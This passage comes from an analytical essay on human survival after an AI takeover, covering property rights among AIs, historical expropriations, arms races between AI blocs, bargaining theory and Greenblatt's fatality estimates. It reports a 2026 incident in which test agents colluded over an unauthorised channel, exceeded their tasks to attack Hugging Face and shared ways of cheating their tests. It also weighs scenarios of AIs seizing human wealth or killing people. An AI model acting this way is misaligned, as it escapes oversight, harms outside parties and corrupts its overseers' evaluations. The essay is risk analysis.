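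Filan pointed out that the risk of a revolt already gives companies a reason to align their AIs. Assadi answered that a revolt would endanger everyone, so a company bears only part of that risk, but it would bear the whole loss if its AIs didn't hand over their wages. This is a good argument that companies would try harder to make AIs pay, but a weaker one that they would make AIs care about people, since a company might be satisfied with a system that reliably handed over its earnings and was indifferent to everything else.

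### When the protection would fail

Assadi accepts that none of this would restrain a single AI that had far outgrown everyone else, because there would be no other AIs to frighten. It could take everything without harming its own economy, and people would live only if it cared about them at least slightly.

Assadi thinks such an AI is unlikely because it would probably require a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve their own software faster and faster without waiting for new chips. Whether this happens depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that *r* has been above 1 in recent years. But researchers also had growing supplies of chips and data in those years. Those supplies couldn't keep pace with an explosion,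 so he puts the chance of one at 5–10%.

Since he wrote this, AI has taken over much more of the research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated research intern, able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed. Results were less impressive in an independent test by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which gave agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers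 who wrote the papers rejected both results.

None of these findings measures *r*. AIs could do all the research and still make slow progress if they ran short of chips. But Assadi also expects people and AIs to work together for a long time because AIs are brilliant at some tasks and hopeless at others, and that expectation looks shakier than it did in January. His 5–10% now seems somewhat low. (In the interview, he gave the same range for a different question, the risk of extinction or something similar if people adopted his plan, and guessed that the risk might be twice as high if they didn't.)

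The protection could also fail if AIs became so good at cooperating that they no longer needed property rights. They could agree to rob humans but not each other, and trust one another to keep the agreement. Assadi doubts that they would ever trust one another so completely, since even perfectly rational parties can hide information and break promises. He adds that sophisticated organisations rarely rob simpler ones. Amazon uses legal and technical systems that a man selling ice cream on the beach might never understand, but it doesn't take his stall. However, the ice cream seller is protected by police and courts that Amazon doesn't run, whereas AIs that held effectively all power would run both.

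Filan thought that people might look more like animals than like ice cream sellers. Assadi borrowed an answer from the researcher Katja Grace, who argues that people don't trade with ants mainly because ants can't understand an offer. If they could, people would gladly hire them to clean the insides of pipes. Since people do understand offers, AIs could include them in simple arrangements even if people couldn't understand more advanced ones. This explains why AIs might hire people, but it is less helpful for people who have nothing to offer.

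Finally, AIs might agree to respect one another's property and nobody else's. Assadi asks why they would divide the world into humans and AIs, when mixed alliances seem just as natural. He fears this division most if people deny AIs any rights, because slave revolts have sometimes ended in the massacre of free people. Giving AIs property would at least make the two groups less distinct, but earlier societies have often been willing to take property from people who shared a market with them.

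### What happened to earlier owners

Assadi's main evidence that expropriation ruins economies is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, seized grain and suppressed private trade between 1918 and 1921. He told AXRP that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Historians give similar figures, but Russia was also fighting a civil war and had just lost a world war. *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (Markevich and Harrison, 2011) found that the economy had held up better in the world war than scholars had thought, and correspondingly worse in the civil war. The timing fits Assadi's account, but because the seizures and the fighting happened together, the figures don't show that the loss of property rights caused the whole collapse.

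The Bolsheviks were also robbing people who produced things, and peasants who expected to lose their grain planted less of it. Taking property from idle owners can have very different effects. After the Second World War, Japan's government, under American occupation, forced absentee landlords to sell their land for payments that inflation soon made almost worthless, then sold the land to their tenants. Other owners kept investing, and Japan's economy grew very fast over the next two decades. If the reform frightened anyone, *L* was too small to notice. This is a serious problem for Assadi's argument, because a retired humanity would resemble those landlords much more than Russia's peasants. The landlords survived, but they could still farm or find other work.

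A footnote in Salib and Goldstein's article gives an example that supports his argument better. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants could not collect debts from the imprisoned merchants, so they became reluctant to do business with anyone in Portugal. Unlike Japan's landlords, these victims owed money to people who could take their business elsewhere. This suggests that people would be safer if their wealth were tied to that of many AIs, for example through the same banks and companies, than if they kept it separate.

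Assadi has to explain why the United States took so much land from Native Americans if doing so was bad for business, and he argues that it was a mistake. President Thomas Jefferson wanted tribes to adopt modern farming so that they would need less land and could give up the rest without harm. Andrew Jackson's government later broke its treaties with the Cherokee and other nations and forced them west, which taught the remaining tribes not to trust American promises. Expulsion was expensive, and about 1,500 American soldiers died, most of them from disease, in a seven-year war against Seminoles who refused to leave Florida.

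But Jefferson's policy was harsher than this suggests. In 1803, he wrote to the governor of the Indiana Territory that he would be glad to see influential Native Americans fall into debt at government trading posts, because they would then give up land to pay. An act that harms a country can still reward the people who push for it. Claudio Saunt's history *Unworthy Republic* (2020) describes how southern planters and northern investors profited from the expulsions of Native Americans.

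The Cherokee already had much of what Assadi recommends. They traded with their neighbours, ran modern farms, and had a written constitution and a newspaper. In 1832, the Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over their territory, but Georgia ignored the ruling. The federal government expelled about 16,000 Cherokee later that decade, and by the traditional estimate about 4,000 died. White Americans still trusted that the government would not take their own farms, because they saw themselves as separate from the Cherokee. AIs could see themselves as separate from people in a similar way, and trust that their own property would be safe even if human property were taken.

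Assadi considers the British colonisation of Tasmania the most plausible case of total expropriation that benefited those who carried it out. He attributes this to an enormous gap in technology and says the British had no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with. Historians dispute much of this account. From the mid-1820s to the early 1830s, colonists and Aboriginal Tasmanians fought the Black War, which killed more than 200 colonists and probably at least 600 Aboriginal people. The colonial government then sent an envoy, George Augustus Robinson, who travelled with Aboriginal guides and persuaded the remaining groups to stop fighting. The historian Henry Reynolds argues that they did so on agreed terms, which the government broke. Officials sent about 200 survivors to Flinders Island, where most of them died, largely from disease. Descendants of Aboriginal Tasmanians still live in Tasmania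 today.

If Reynolds is right, the Tasmanians and the colonists were able to negotiate. The Tasmanians lost everything because they could not enforce the agreement once they had stopped fighting. People would have the same problem with AIs, however well they could communicate.

Some other conquerors took less from the people they defeated. Assadi said on AXRP that the Mongols planned to turn conquered China into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax it instead, and that the Spanish made the Aztec royal family into nobles. But the Mongols spared the Chinese because living farmers paid taxes, and people left without work by AI could not. In Mexico, the native population fell by perhaps 80–90% in the century after the conquest, mainly from disease. A few families kept their property while most of the people around them died, so the survival of some property rights is weak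 evidence of how many people will live.

### Robbing people who do no work

Filan suggested that AIs might draw another line, between owners who contribute to the economy and owners who don't. An AI with a job could then support the seizure of human wealth without feeling threatened. Assadi replied that almost every AI will eventually become obsolete. By then it may have savings of its own, and it would not want a rule that anyone who stops working loses everything.

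This is Assadi's best argument, but it assumes that AIs will care about keeping their savings after they stop being useful. An AI might instead upgrade itself indefinitely, or willingly leave everything to a better successor with the same goals. AI progress might also reach a limit, so that the most advanced AIs had no successors to fear. Filan imagined such a case, in which those AIs did 60% of all work. Assadi thought they would still want to avoid a strike by the weaker AIs that did the other 40%.

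But strong AIs could replace the striking weaker AIs with copies of themselves, running on the strikers' own computers. No human conqueror could do that, and Filan thought it would make conquest more tempting. Assadi replied that computers are easier to destroy than land, so weaker AIs could threaten to blow up their own data centres. He also expects the economy to keep needing small, cheap models for repetitive work, so strong AIs that seized the weaker AIs' computers would have to build replacements for them. Filan and Assadi agreed that nobody knows how well AIs could protect their hardware.

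Filan also worried about a chain reaction. He imagined that each AI had a 0.5% chance of trying to take human property. If 200 AIs made this choice independently, the chance that at least one would try is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Assadi found this somewhat concerning. He thought other AIs might stop the thief to protect the system, much as the United States should have stopped settlers from invading Cherokee land. If they failed, the remaining AIs would have less reason to hold back, because confidence would already have been damaged.

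AIs could take nearly everything and still leave people enough to live on. Suppose people owned 10% of all wealth and the AIs took nine-tenths of that share. People would still own 1% of all wealth, which could support everyone if the economy had grown enough. The AIs would have gained almost as much as if they had taken everything, and people would be less desperate and so have less reason to sabotage factories. Assadi expects some wars, revolutions and confiscations, but thinks total expropriation would be rare. Even if he is wrong about how secure human property would be, he could be right that most people would survive.

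### Losing property without a crime

AIs that controlled the legislature could legally take everything people own by taxing them. Salib and Goldstein discuss the opposite danger, that human voters might tax AIs so heavily that the AIs' rights became worthless. They think governments would hold back, as they generally do with foreign companies and with immigrants who cannot vote, because such a heavy tax would destroy the benefits of doing business with them. This reason for restraint would not protect human owners who do no work, because taking their property would not reduce production.

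A land tax would be especially dangerous. Economists like it because, unlike a tax on work or machinery, it doesn't reduce the supply of what it taxes. AIs could therefore impose one without causing the fall in investment that Assadi expects to deter them. A tax on minerals in the ground would work in much the same way, as would a tax on matter itself in a very advanced economy.

The hectare discussed earlier could earn $800 a year from wheat or $26,000 from solar power. A 4% tax on the potential solar earnings would be $1,040, more than the whole wheat crop is worth. The owner could rent the land to a power company, pay the tax and buy food with what was left, as long as somebody still sold food. But a tax that took nearly all the rent would leave the owner with almost no income from the land, even though they still owned it.

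A tax on all wealth could ruin people even if everyone paid the same rate. Suppose someone's investments return 5% a year and are worth a hundred times their yearly living costs, which stay constant.

| Yearly tax on wealth | How long the investments last |
|---|---|
| 4% | indefinitely |
| 6% | about 69 years |
| 8% | about 46 years |

An AI with a job could pay the same 8% out of its wages. The tax would not single out humans, so it would not obviously threaten working AIs, and it might even look fair.

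Native Americans in the United States lost much of their land in this way. The General Allotment Act of 1887 divided many reservations into individual plots and opened much of the remaining land to settlers. Native Americans who received full title to their plots had to pay property tax, and many lost them to tax sales, debts or fraud. Native landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934. The Native population began to recover during those decades, so even losses on this scale need not lead to extinction. But Native Americans could still fall back on work, which people could not do once AI had replaced them.

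Shareholders could also lose wealth through dilution. If a company gave its AI managers new shares equal to 20% of the existing ones every year, people who began with 10% of the company would own about 0.04% after 30 years. They might still grow richer if the company's value rose by more than 20% a year. They also wouldn't lose anything if the company sold the new shares at a fair price, because the money it received would make up for their smaller stake. Dilution amounts to theft when insiders pay too little. Lawsuits can sometimes remedy this. Eduardo Saverin, a co-founder of Facebook, sued after new shares reduced his stake, and his settlement eventually made him a billionaire. People would have less hope of winning if the managers and judges were AIs and the accounts were too complicated for humans to follow.

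Assadi's reasoning is a good reply to some of this. AIs would own shares too, and those that didn't run a company would want protection from those that did. If people held the same shares as AI investors, managers could not dilute one group without diluting the other. Retired AIs, if there were any, would also vote against heavy taxes on idle wealth. People would be more exposed if they kept their wealth in farmland or in a special fund for humans, because AIs could tax or confiscate those without losing any of their own savings. A law that exempted a small amount of property from all taxes could keep everyone alive at little cost to the AIs, but the AIs would have no selfish reason to keep it.

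Pollution is harder to deal with, because AIs could respect every deed and bank account and still let industry make Earth too hot for people to live on. Salib and Goldstein want AIs to be able to sue anyone who damages their property, and people could use the same right against AI-run industry. But a court might only order the polluters to pay damages, which would not cool the planet. AIs would also have little reason to fear that the pollution would harm them next, because machines can tolerate conditions that people cannot.

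### People who own almost nothing

Even perfectly secure property rights protect only people with property. The *World Inequality Report 2022* (Chancel, Piketty and colleagues) estimates that the poorer half of the world's adults own about 2% of its wealth, or roughly $4,100 each after adjusting for local prices. At a 5% return, that provides $205 a year. If staying alive costs about $1,000 a year, they would need about five times as much wealth, relative to the price of necessities, to live on the returns. An AI boom might increase the wealth of people who own land or shares that much, but many of the poorest own only a few household goods or owe more than they own.

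Hanson's retirees would therefore need someone to provide their pensions. The invested payments that *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* proposes could do this if governments made them early enough. AIs that respected property would then have the same reasons to respect these holdings as any others. If governments waited until after the takeover, billions of people would depend on the generosity of AIs or richer humans, even if nobody stole anything from them.

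## Several AI systems competing for control

Property law among AIs could protect people only if several AIs held power and each feared what the others might do. But AIs that fear one another may also fight. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. His main concern is what rivals would do to win, such as building industry as fast as possible or taking resources that people need, though weapons could also kill people directly.

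### How a race makes people more expensive to spare

Keeping Earth livable might slow AI-run industry by about a month. A united AI society would lose less than a billionth of its eventual resources to that delay, but an AI competing with others might never make up the lost month. Christiano points out that going a few days faster gains AIs as a whole almost nothing, but can give one of them a much larger share of the total.

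Take two equal blocs, each a group of AIs that act together, whose industry doubles in a time *D*. If one bloc pauses for a time *t* to protect people while the other keeps growing, the share of all industry that belongs to the first falls from 50% to

1 / (1 + 2^(*t*/*D*)).

| Length of the pause | Share if industry doubles monthly | Share if industry doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 49.4% | 49.95% |
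| One month | 33.3% | 48.6% |
| One year | 0.02% | 33.3% |

Both blocs grow at the same rate after the pause, so the one that waited stays behind. If industry doubles every month, a bloc that pauses for a month loses about 17% of everything there is to win, roughly 170 million times the billionth that a united society would give up. Even if industry doubles only once a year, the bloc loses 1.4%. An AI that valued human survival at a thousandth of everything it could gain would let people die in both cases.

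The length of the pause matters only relative to industry's doubling time. Christiano says that on MIRI's view of AI progress, which he finds implausible, protecting people would delay an AI by hours or days. If industry doubled every few days, a few days' pause would still cut the bloc's share to a third.

Pausing hurts a bloc more when it has more competitors. If ten equal blocs each double in size every month, one that paused for a month would fall from 10% of the total to about 5%, losing nearly half its share. With only two blocs, it would lose a third.

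These figures could overstate the loss. A bloc might catch up later, or the rivals might agree on borders in advance and each fill its own territory in its own time. But if the race ends in a war, they could understate it. In some simple models of combat, a side's chance of winning depends on the square of its strength. A bloc half the size of its rival would then win only

1 / (1 + 2²) = 20%

of the time, when without the pause it would have won half the time.

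### Why restraint by most AIs is not enough

Some AIs might not want to expand quickly. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt argues that their restraint would not save people if other AIs did want to, unless all the AIs reached an agreement or the restrained ones fought the rest. All of them would release waste heat into the same atmosphere, so rapid expansion by some could heat the planet for everyone.

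Industry would release as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun after about 12.6 doublings of today's energy use. If ten blocs divided today's energy use equally and nine of them stopped growing, the tenth could still reach that level alone. It would need only

log₂(10) ≈ 3.3

more doublings. If its industry doubled monthly, the restraint of nine-tenths of the world's AIs would give people a little over three extra months.

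The nine could attack the tenth, but people would then be living in a war zone. In Critch's production web scenario, competing companies ruin the environment without fighting, and again no single participant can prevent it by holding back.

The risk of conflict between AI systems depends only partly on what each AI values. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that several powerful AI systems might fail to reach a bargain, with catastrophic results, and that aligning each of them would not reduce this risk enough.

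### One attacker among many

Greenblatt's point that more rogue AIs make a deliberate pandemic likelier applies here too, and a simple calculation shows how quickly the risk could grow. If each of 20 rogue AIs independently has a 2% chance of being in a position to gain from mass death, the chance that at least one is in that position is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

With 100 such AIs, it would be about 87%.

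An AI that could gain from an attack might still fail to carry it out because other AIs could have reasons to stop it, especially if they relied on human workers or had human allies. If they stopped half of all attempts, the chance that at least one of 20 AIs would attack successfully would be about 18%.

The calculation also treats the 20 AIs as independent, which they might not be. Copies of one model would probably make similar choices in similar situations. If all 20 always had the same motives, the chance would be only 2%, but they might then all attack together. The risk depends on how many different kinds of AI have escaped and how much their circumstances differ, so a count of running copies could be very misleading.

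### How several AIs could help people survive

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude, in a draft paper, that people would be safer with several superintelligences than with one. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 90% chance that people have no AI on their side, but if many AIs remain, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side.

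An AI would not have to share human values fully to be useful here. It would only have to care enough to pay for people's survival. If each of 20 AIs had an independent 10% chance of caring that much, the chance that at least one did would be

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

This answer to the 33% above is weaker than it looks, because a protector has a harder job than an attacker. An attacker might need to succeed only once, while a protector would have to keep people safe from every other AI for as long as those people lived. The protector also could not keep the planet cool by itself.

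A bloc that wanted to protect humans could pay the others to help. If the other blocs would lose a billionth of their resources by slowing down together, a protector that owned a tenth of the world could compensate them all about a hundred million times over. But no bloc would accept a billionth of its resources to slow down alone, because it would fall behind the others.

People might also be useful as allies. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. In a close contest, an AI bloc might want human soldiers and engineers, or access to land and data centres that people still controlled. Greenblatt suggests that an AI might spare people to keep human allies, which seems more plausible when rivals are competing for the same allies. But people who help one bloc give its rivals a reason to attack them, and their help is valuable only until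 machines can replace it.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of fighting between AIs. Their preference for several AIs depends on long wars being rare, and they acknowledge that gambling on a single AI might be safer if wars were frequent.

An agreement between the blocs would remove most of this danger. If both paused for the same month, each would keep its 50% and would again lose less than a billionth by sparing people. Much therefore depends on whether rival AIs could make and enforce such an agreement.

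### Why rivals might fail to agree

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* asks when AI and humanity would fight if their power were roughly equal. It uses the bargaining model of war, set out by the political scientist James Fearon in 1995. Goldstein excludes AIs that are far stronger than people because they would have no reason to bargain with us, just as people have no reason to bargain with ants. Rival AIs might stay much closer in power to one another, so the theory may fit them better than it fits AI and humanity. The AI Safety Book, an online textbook, applies the same theory to conflict between AI agents.

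One reader of Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* complained that it seems to assume a unified human side and a unified AI side. Goldstein replied that his argument requires only one AI, or several acting together, with enough power to compete with human states. The complaint is a good reason to ask whether the AIs would fight among themselves.

In the model, sides A and B compete for resources worth 1 in total. War destroys a share *d* of them, and A wins what is left with probability *p*. A can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from a war, and B can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). If the sides are equal and war destroys a fifth, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Any division that gives both sides more than 0.4 is then better for both than fighting. There is always a division that both sides prefer to war, as long as war destroys something and they agree about the odds. A clause to keep Earth habitable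 would be a tiny part of such a deal.

The sides might disagree about the odds, however. Let *p*ₐ be A's estimate of its own chance of winning, and *p*ᵦ be B's estimate of A's chance. No division can satisfy both when

*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ > *d* / (1 − *d*).

If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake (*d* = 0.2), no peaceful split satisfies both sides once their estimates of one side's chance of winning differ by more than 25 percentage points. For example, if each side thinks it has a 65% chance of winning, the estimates differ by 30 points. Each side expects 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 from war, so together they would need at least 1.04 to keep the peace, but there is only 1 to divide.

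Goldstein expects such disagreements because AI capabilities are hard to measure. Test scores don't show the odds of winning a war, and researchers have little insight into how AI systems reach their goals. There are also no past wars of this kind to judge from, and both sides might bluff.

AIs may be better than people at solving this problem. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests that an AI could let a rival inspect copies of it until the rival understood the AI's commitments. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton study agents that can examine one another and disclose private information conditionally. But the rival would have to check that the copies were genuine, and inspecting them would not reveal a weapons factory that the AI didn't know about. The Center on Long-Term Risk also lists strategic pressures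 early in AI's rise as one reason AIs might still fight.

Even two sides that agree about the odds may not trust each other to keep a bargain. Goldstein is especially concerned about shifts in power. Suppose that the resources at stake are worth 1 now and 10 later, and that war destroys a fifth of both. A bloc with an even chance of winning can expect

0.5 × 0.8 × (1 + 10) = 4.4

if it fights now. If it waits and its chance falls to a third, its rival could offer it everything today but would later have to give it only what it could win by fighting then. Waiting would be worth

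1 + (1/3 × 0.8 × 10) ≈ 3.7.

The weakening bloc does better to attack at once. Both sides would prefer an equal split for ever, worth 5.5 to each, but the weakening bloc cannot trust the side gaining power to honour it. Goldstein gives the example of Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from gaining power later. He thinks sudden shifts in power are the most dangerous, because rational opponents may be able to adjust their bargains to gradual ones. AI could cause sudden shifts if new abilities appeared unexpectedly or if AIs rapidly improved themselves.

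A pact to slow industrial growth would be vulnerable to cheating. If two blocs start out equal and industry can double every month, a bloc that cheats for one month leaves the honest bloc with a third of the total, and the honest bloc may then be too weak to punish it. Rivals could probably spot new factories within days, but secret software improvements would be much harder to detect.

One possible solution is a "value handshake", in which the rivals build a new AI whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Consensus-1, the compromise between the American and Chinese AIs in *AI 2027*, is very similar, and it kills everyone. The bargain serves both AIs well, but neither made human survival a condition. A pact reduces what the parties give up by sparing people, but at least one of them still has to want people alive.

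### Commitments that collide and wars without limits

The ability to make unbreakable promises could cause a war. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes two AIs, Alice and Bob, that can each prove to the other how they will behave in a dispute. Before they bargain, each chooses a program to decide its demands. Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. If Alice locks in a demand for 50% and Bob one for 70%, they cannot both get what they want and may have committed themselves to fight.

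An AI might commit to a firm demand in the hope that its opponent will give way. Suppose two AIs, Alice and Bob, each refuse to look at the other's commitments to show that those commitments cannot influence them. They might avoid disaster by waiting until they understood each other better, but each could worry that the other would commit first. A reader proposed penalizing overlapping demands without making them fatal. In the reader's example, each AI demands 51% and destroys everything its rival takes above 49%. It also destroys another 0.5 percentage points of its rival's share for every point its own share falls below 51%. Both end up with 47%. This would probably destroy less than a total war, although people could still suffer if they depended on what the AIs destroyed.

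If war begins anyway, people's survival depends on whether the AIs limit it. Goldstein uses the following illustrative values:

| | B fights without limits | B limits the war |
|---|---|---|
| **A fights without limits** | 0.1 each | A 0.3, B 0 |
| **A limits the war** | A 0, B 0.3 | 0.4 each |

Both sides do best if both show restraint, but a side that restrains itself alone gets nothing. If *q* is the chance that the other side will limit the war, restraint is the better choice when

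0.4*q* > 0.3*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), or *q* > 0.5.

Each side therefore needs to think that the other will probably hold back. Human enemies have often managed this using what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, obvious stopping places that both sides recognise without discussion. A coastline can serve as one, as can the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons or between soldiers and civilians. These limits tend to work when both sides have something similar to lose.

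Goldstein fears that AIs and humanity would share few limits on how they fight. AIs may have no civilians or cities, and a pathogen that kills people would not harm them. Their data centres may also be in human cities, so an attack on the data centres could kill many people.

Two AI blocs would at least be similar, so each might spare the other's power stations in return for the safety of its own. But such a deal would protect what AIs need, not necessarily what humans need. Neither bloc would have an obvious reason to avoid biological weapons unless it had human allies to lose, and each might see cities mainly as places where its enemy kept computers.

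Some of Goldstein's remedies for a war between AI and humanity would help here too. He suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that humans and AIs would have a border to recognise. Moving data centres away from cities would have a similar benefit in a war between AIs. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's proposal to publish "price lists" for attacks, which might match each human city with a particular computing cluster. An AI bloc that cared about people could announce such a list to its rivals, but the threat would be useless if the bloc lacked the strength to carry it out.

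### How AI agents cooperated in 2026

An incident in July 2026 provided some evidence about how large numbers of AI agents behave together, though nobody has observed powerful AIs negotiating over the world. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an investigation for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 then took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

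The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They divided up work, agreed on who was responsible for shared tools, and developed ways to tell others to wait or stop. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Of 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours, more than 90% quickly joined the attack, though some may have joined only briefly. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

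Some agents also risked failing their own tests to help the group. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra writes that the agents did not free ride by taking what others had learned and contributing nothing. Mutual help on this scale is striking, but some of the agents may have had little to lose, because recruiters often looked for those that had little of their budget left or believed they could no longer get a good score. A reader of Cotra's essay suggested that the agents might simply have been trying very hard to complete their tasks.

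The July incident was mostly cooperation among near-copies. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) says that the main model involved was an internal OpenAI model and that a second, GPT-5.6 Sol, probably accounted for about 5% of the activity. Many of the agents had tests with no legitimate solution, and all of them could benefit from the same way of cheating. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways that groups of AIs can go wrong: they can fight, collude against people's interests, or fail to coordinate. The July incident was mainly collusion. It is much weaker evidence about whether AIs from competing companies, with incompatible goals, could keep a treaty.

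Wijk and colleagues report that coordination even among these agents sometimes broke down into conflict. The researchers had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records because there were too many to check by hand. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reported that they could not be confident of noticing if the model had lied to them. The broad counts are probably more reliable than detailed claims about why each agent acted as it did.

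Cotra thinks similar groups could soon keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Such a group might recruit newer models, gain control over how the company trained their successors, and eventually take over. If that happened, the AIs in power might form one large coalition instead of several rival blocs. They would then have less reason to race each other, so they would give up little by sparing people. But if nearly all of them were copies of one another, it would be less likely that one of them cared about people when the others didn't.

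### If one AI wins quickly

Soares told Christiano that he doesn't expect long fights over resources. He suspects they disagree about how hard it would be for one AI to gain an advantage large enough to end any contest quickly.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple way to think about this. Suppose that the first powerful AI needs a time *A* to prepare an attack, the second AI is a time *L* behind it, and the second AI needs a time *D* to prepare a defence once it has caught up. The first AI wins outright when

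*A* < *L* + *D*.

In one example, the average lag is 60 (in days, say), the attack time 6 and the defence time 3. With modest uncertainty about each figure, the first AI is almost certain to end up alone. If the lag averages 15 and an attack takes 30, the chance of that outcome falls to about 0.3%. The model assumes that the first AI attacks as soon as it can and that a successful attack permanently removes its rival from power.

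Some research suggests that in cyberattacks, the attacker has the advantage when both sides invest little. If each side finds one flaw in the defender's software, they have probably found different flaws, so the attacker can use the one it found. With enough investment, the defender can find and fix nearly all of them. This gives some reason to doubt Soares, because very capable AIs might defend themselves well enough to prolong a contest, but only if their defences were ready before the attack.

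A short contest would limit the harm to people from waste heat, which would do little damage during the first seven doublings of today's energy use. If industry doubled monthly and one AI won within seven months, waste heat would probably not have made the planet unlivable, though the fighting or other pollution might have. The winner could then slow its industrial growth without falling behind a rival.

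An AI that slowed down to protect people would probably not win the contest. An AI that cared slightly about people would therefore have good reason to win first and protect them afterwards, so the winner's ruthlessness during the contest would be weak evidence of how it would treat the survivors.

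## What the published estimates say about each route

Several people have estimated how many humans would survive an AI takeover, but mostly without separating the routes. Greenblatt made the most detailed attempt in his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, where he sorts deaths by cause instead of by route: industrial expansion, AIs that want people dead, and the takeover itself. Each cause can occur on more than one route. For example, waste heat from industrial expansion could kill people after a single AI has won, or while several AIs are still racing one another.

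### Greenblatt's estimate, line by line

Greenblatt begins with his 85% chance that AIs in control would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. Because sparing people would take so little, a small motive would usually be enough, but he sees about a 20% chance that it would fail, for instance because the AIs were impatient or locked in an industrial race. That leaves

0.85 × 0.80 = 68%,

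which he rounds to 70%. He also sees about a 30% chance that the AIs would care much more, enough to give up over a thousandth of what they could gain. Strong caring would overcome most of the reasons for failure, so he lowers the 20% to 15%, which raises the result to about 72%.

In the other 28% of cases, industrial expansion would kill a large share of humanity. Greenblatt lowers this to 25% because some AIs might not want to expand quickly. He thinks everyone would die in 15% of cases, so in the remaining 10% a large share would die and some people would live.

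He does not explain how he gets from 25% to 15%. But 15% is also the chance that the AIs have no motive at all to keep people alive, and he says such AIs would kill everyone. The remaining 10 percentage points would then roughly match the chance that the AIs care slightly but not enough.

AIs might also want to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing them. Humans feature heavily in training, so an AI could end up with odd and very specific desires about them, such as rewiring everyone's brain to approve of it. Greenblatt thinks an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific. He estimates an 8% chance that AIs kill many people because of such desires and a 4% chance that they kill everyone. For the takeover itself, he uses the 5% chance of extinction discussed earlier.

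| Cause | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| AIs that want people dead | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 5% |
| Sum | 24% |

Greenblatt calls this about 25%. Adding the lines slightly overstates the total because it double-counts cases where more than one cause would have killed everyone. If the causes were independent, the total would be 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 22%, but a difference of two or three points hardly matters with inputs this rough.

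In the 75% of cases with survivors, he expects about 35% of people to die. Expected fatalities are therefore

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51,

or about 50%. He gives no calculation for the 35% either, but his other figures nearly reproduce it. He attributes about 14 percentage points of expected deaths to expansions that leave survivors. Spread over the 85% of cases in which expansion does not kill everyone, that is about 16% of people. The takeover kills about 21% on average when it leaves survivors, and AIs that want people dead might add 3%. If these deaths are independent, the share of people who die is

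1 − 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97 ≈ 36%.

So the estimate is internally consistent, though its inputs are guesses. About half of the expected deaths occur in futures where humanity survives.

### How much depends on motives

The 85% carries most of the weight. It can be checked against Greenblatt's later figures in the Redwood Research discussion, 35% for AIs that care for their own reasons and 75% for trade with distant beings. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be

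1 − 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 84%,

which is almost exactly his original figure. But the 75% applies only to AIs that care about such trade. If half of them did, the chance from trade would fall to 37.5% and the combined chance to about 59%. Greenblatt also accepts that the two are correlated. If humans, on reflection, would not bother to rescue other humans, he would take that as evidence against both kind AIs and generous trading partners. Correlation of this kind makes it likelier that both motives are missing.

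If AIs with no motive to spare humans always kill everyone through industrial expansion, lowering the chance of slight caring from 85% to 59% raises the chance of extinction by this route from 15% to 41%. The total chance of extinction rises from about 25% to nearly 50%. One reader of the notes put all the reasons for slight caring together at no more than 10–15%. With that figure, the same method gives about a 90% chance of extinction. The two men can therefore reach almost opposite conclusions because they disagree about slight caring, even if they agree about industry, pathogens and the price of shelters.

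Greenblatt has revised his numbers more than once. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first gave a 50% chance that AIs in control would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that they would then kill everyone, which implies a 33% chance of extinction. He later changed this to a 40% chance that more than half of people would die and a 20% chance that more than 99% would. After publishing the 2025 notes, he became less optimistic. He put the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people at about 35%, and the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%, adding that much of the change came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction. If the 25% covers only industrial expansion, as the 35% does, his method now gives a total of about 33%.

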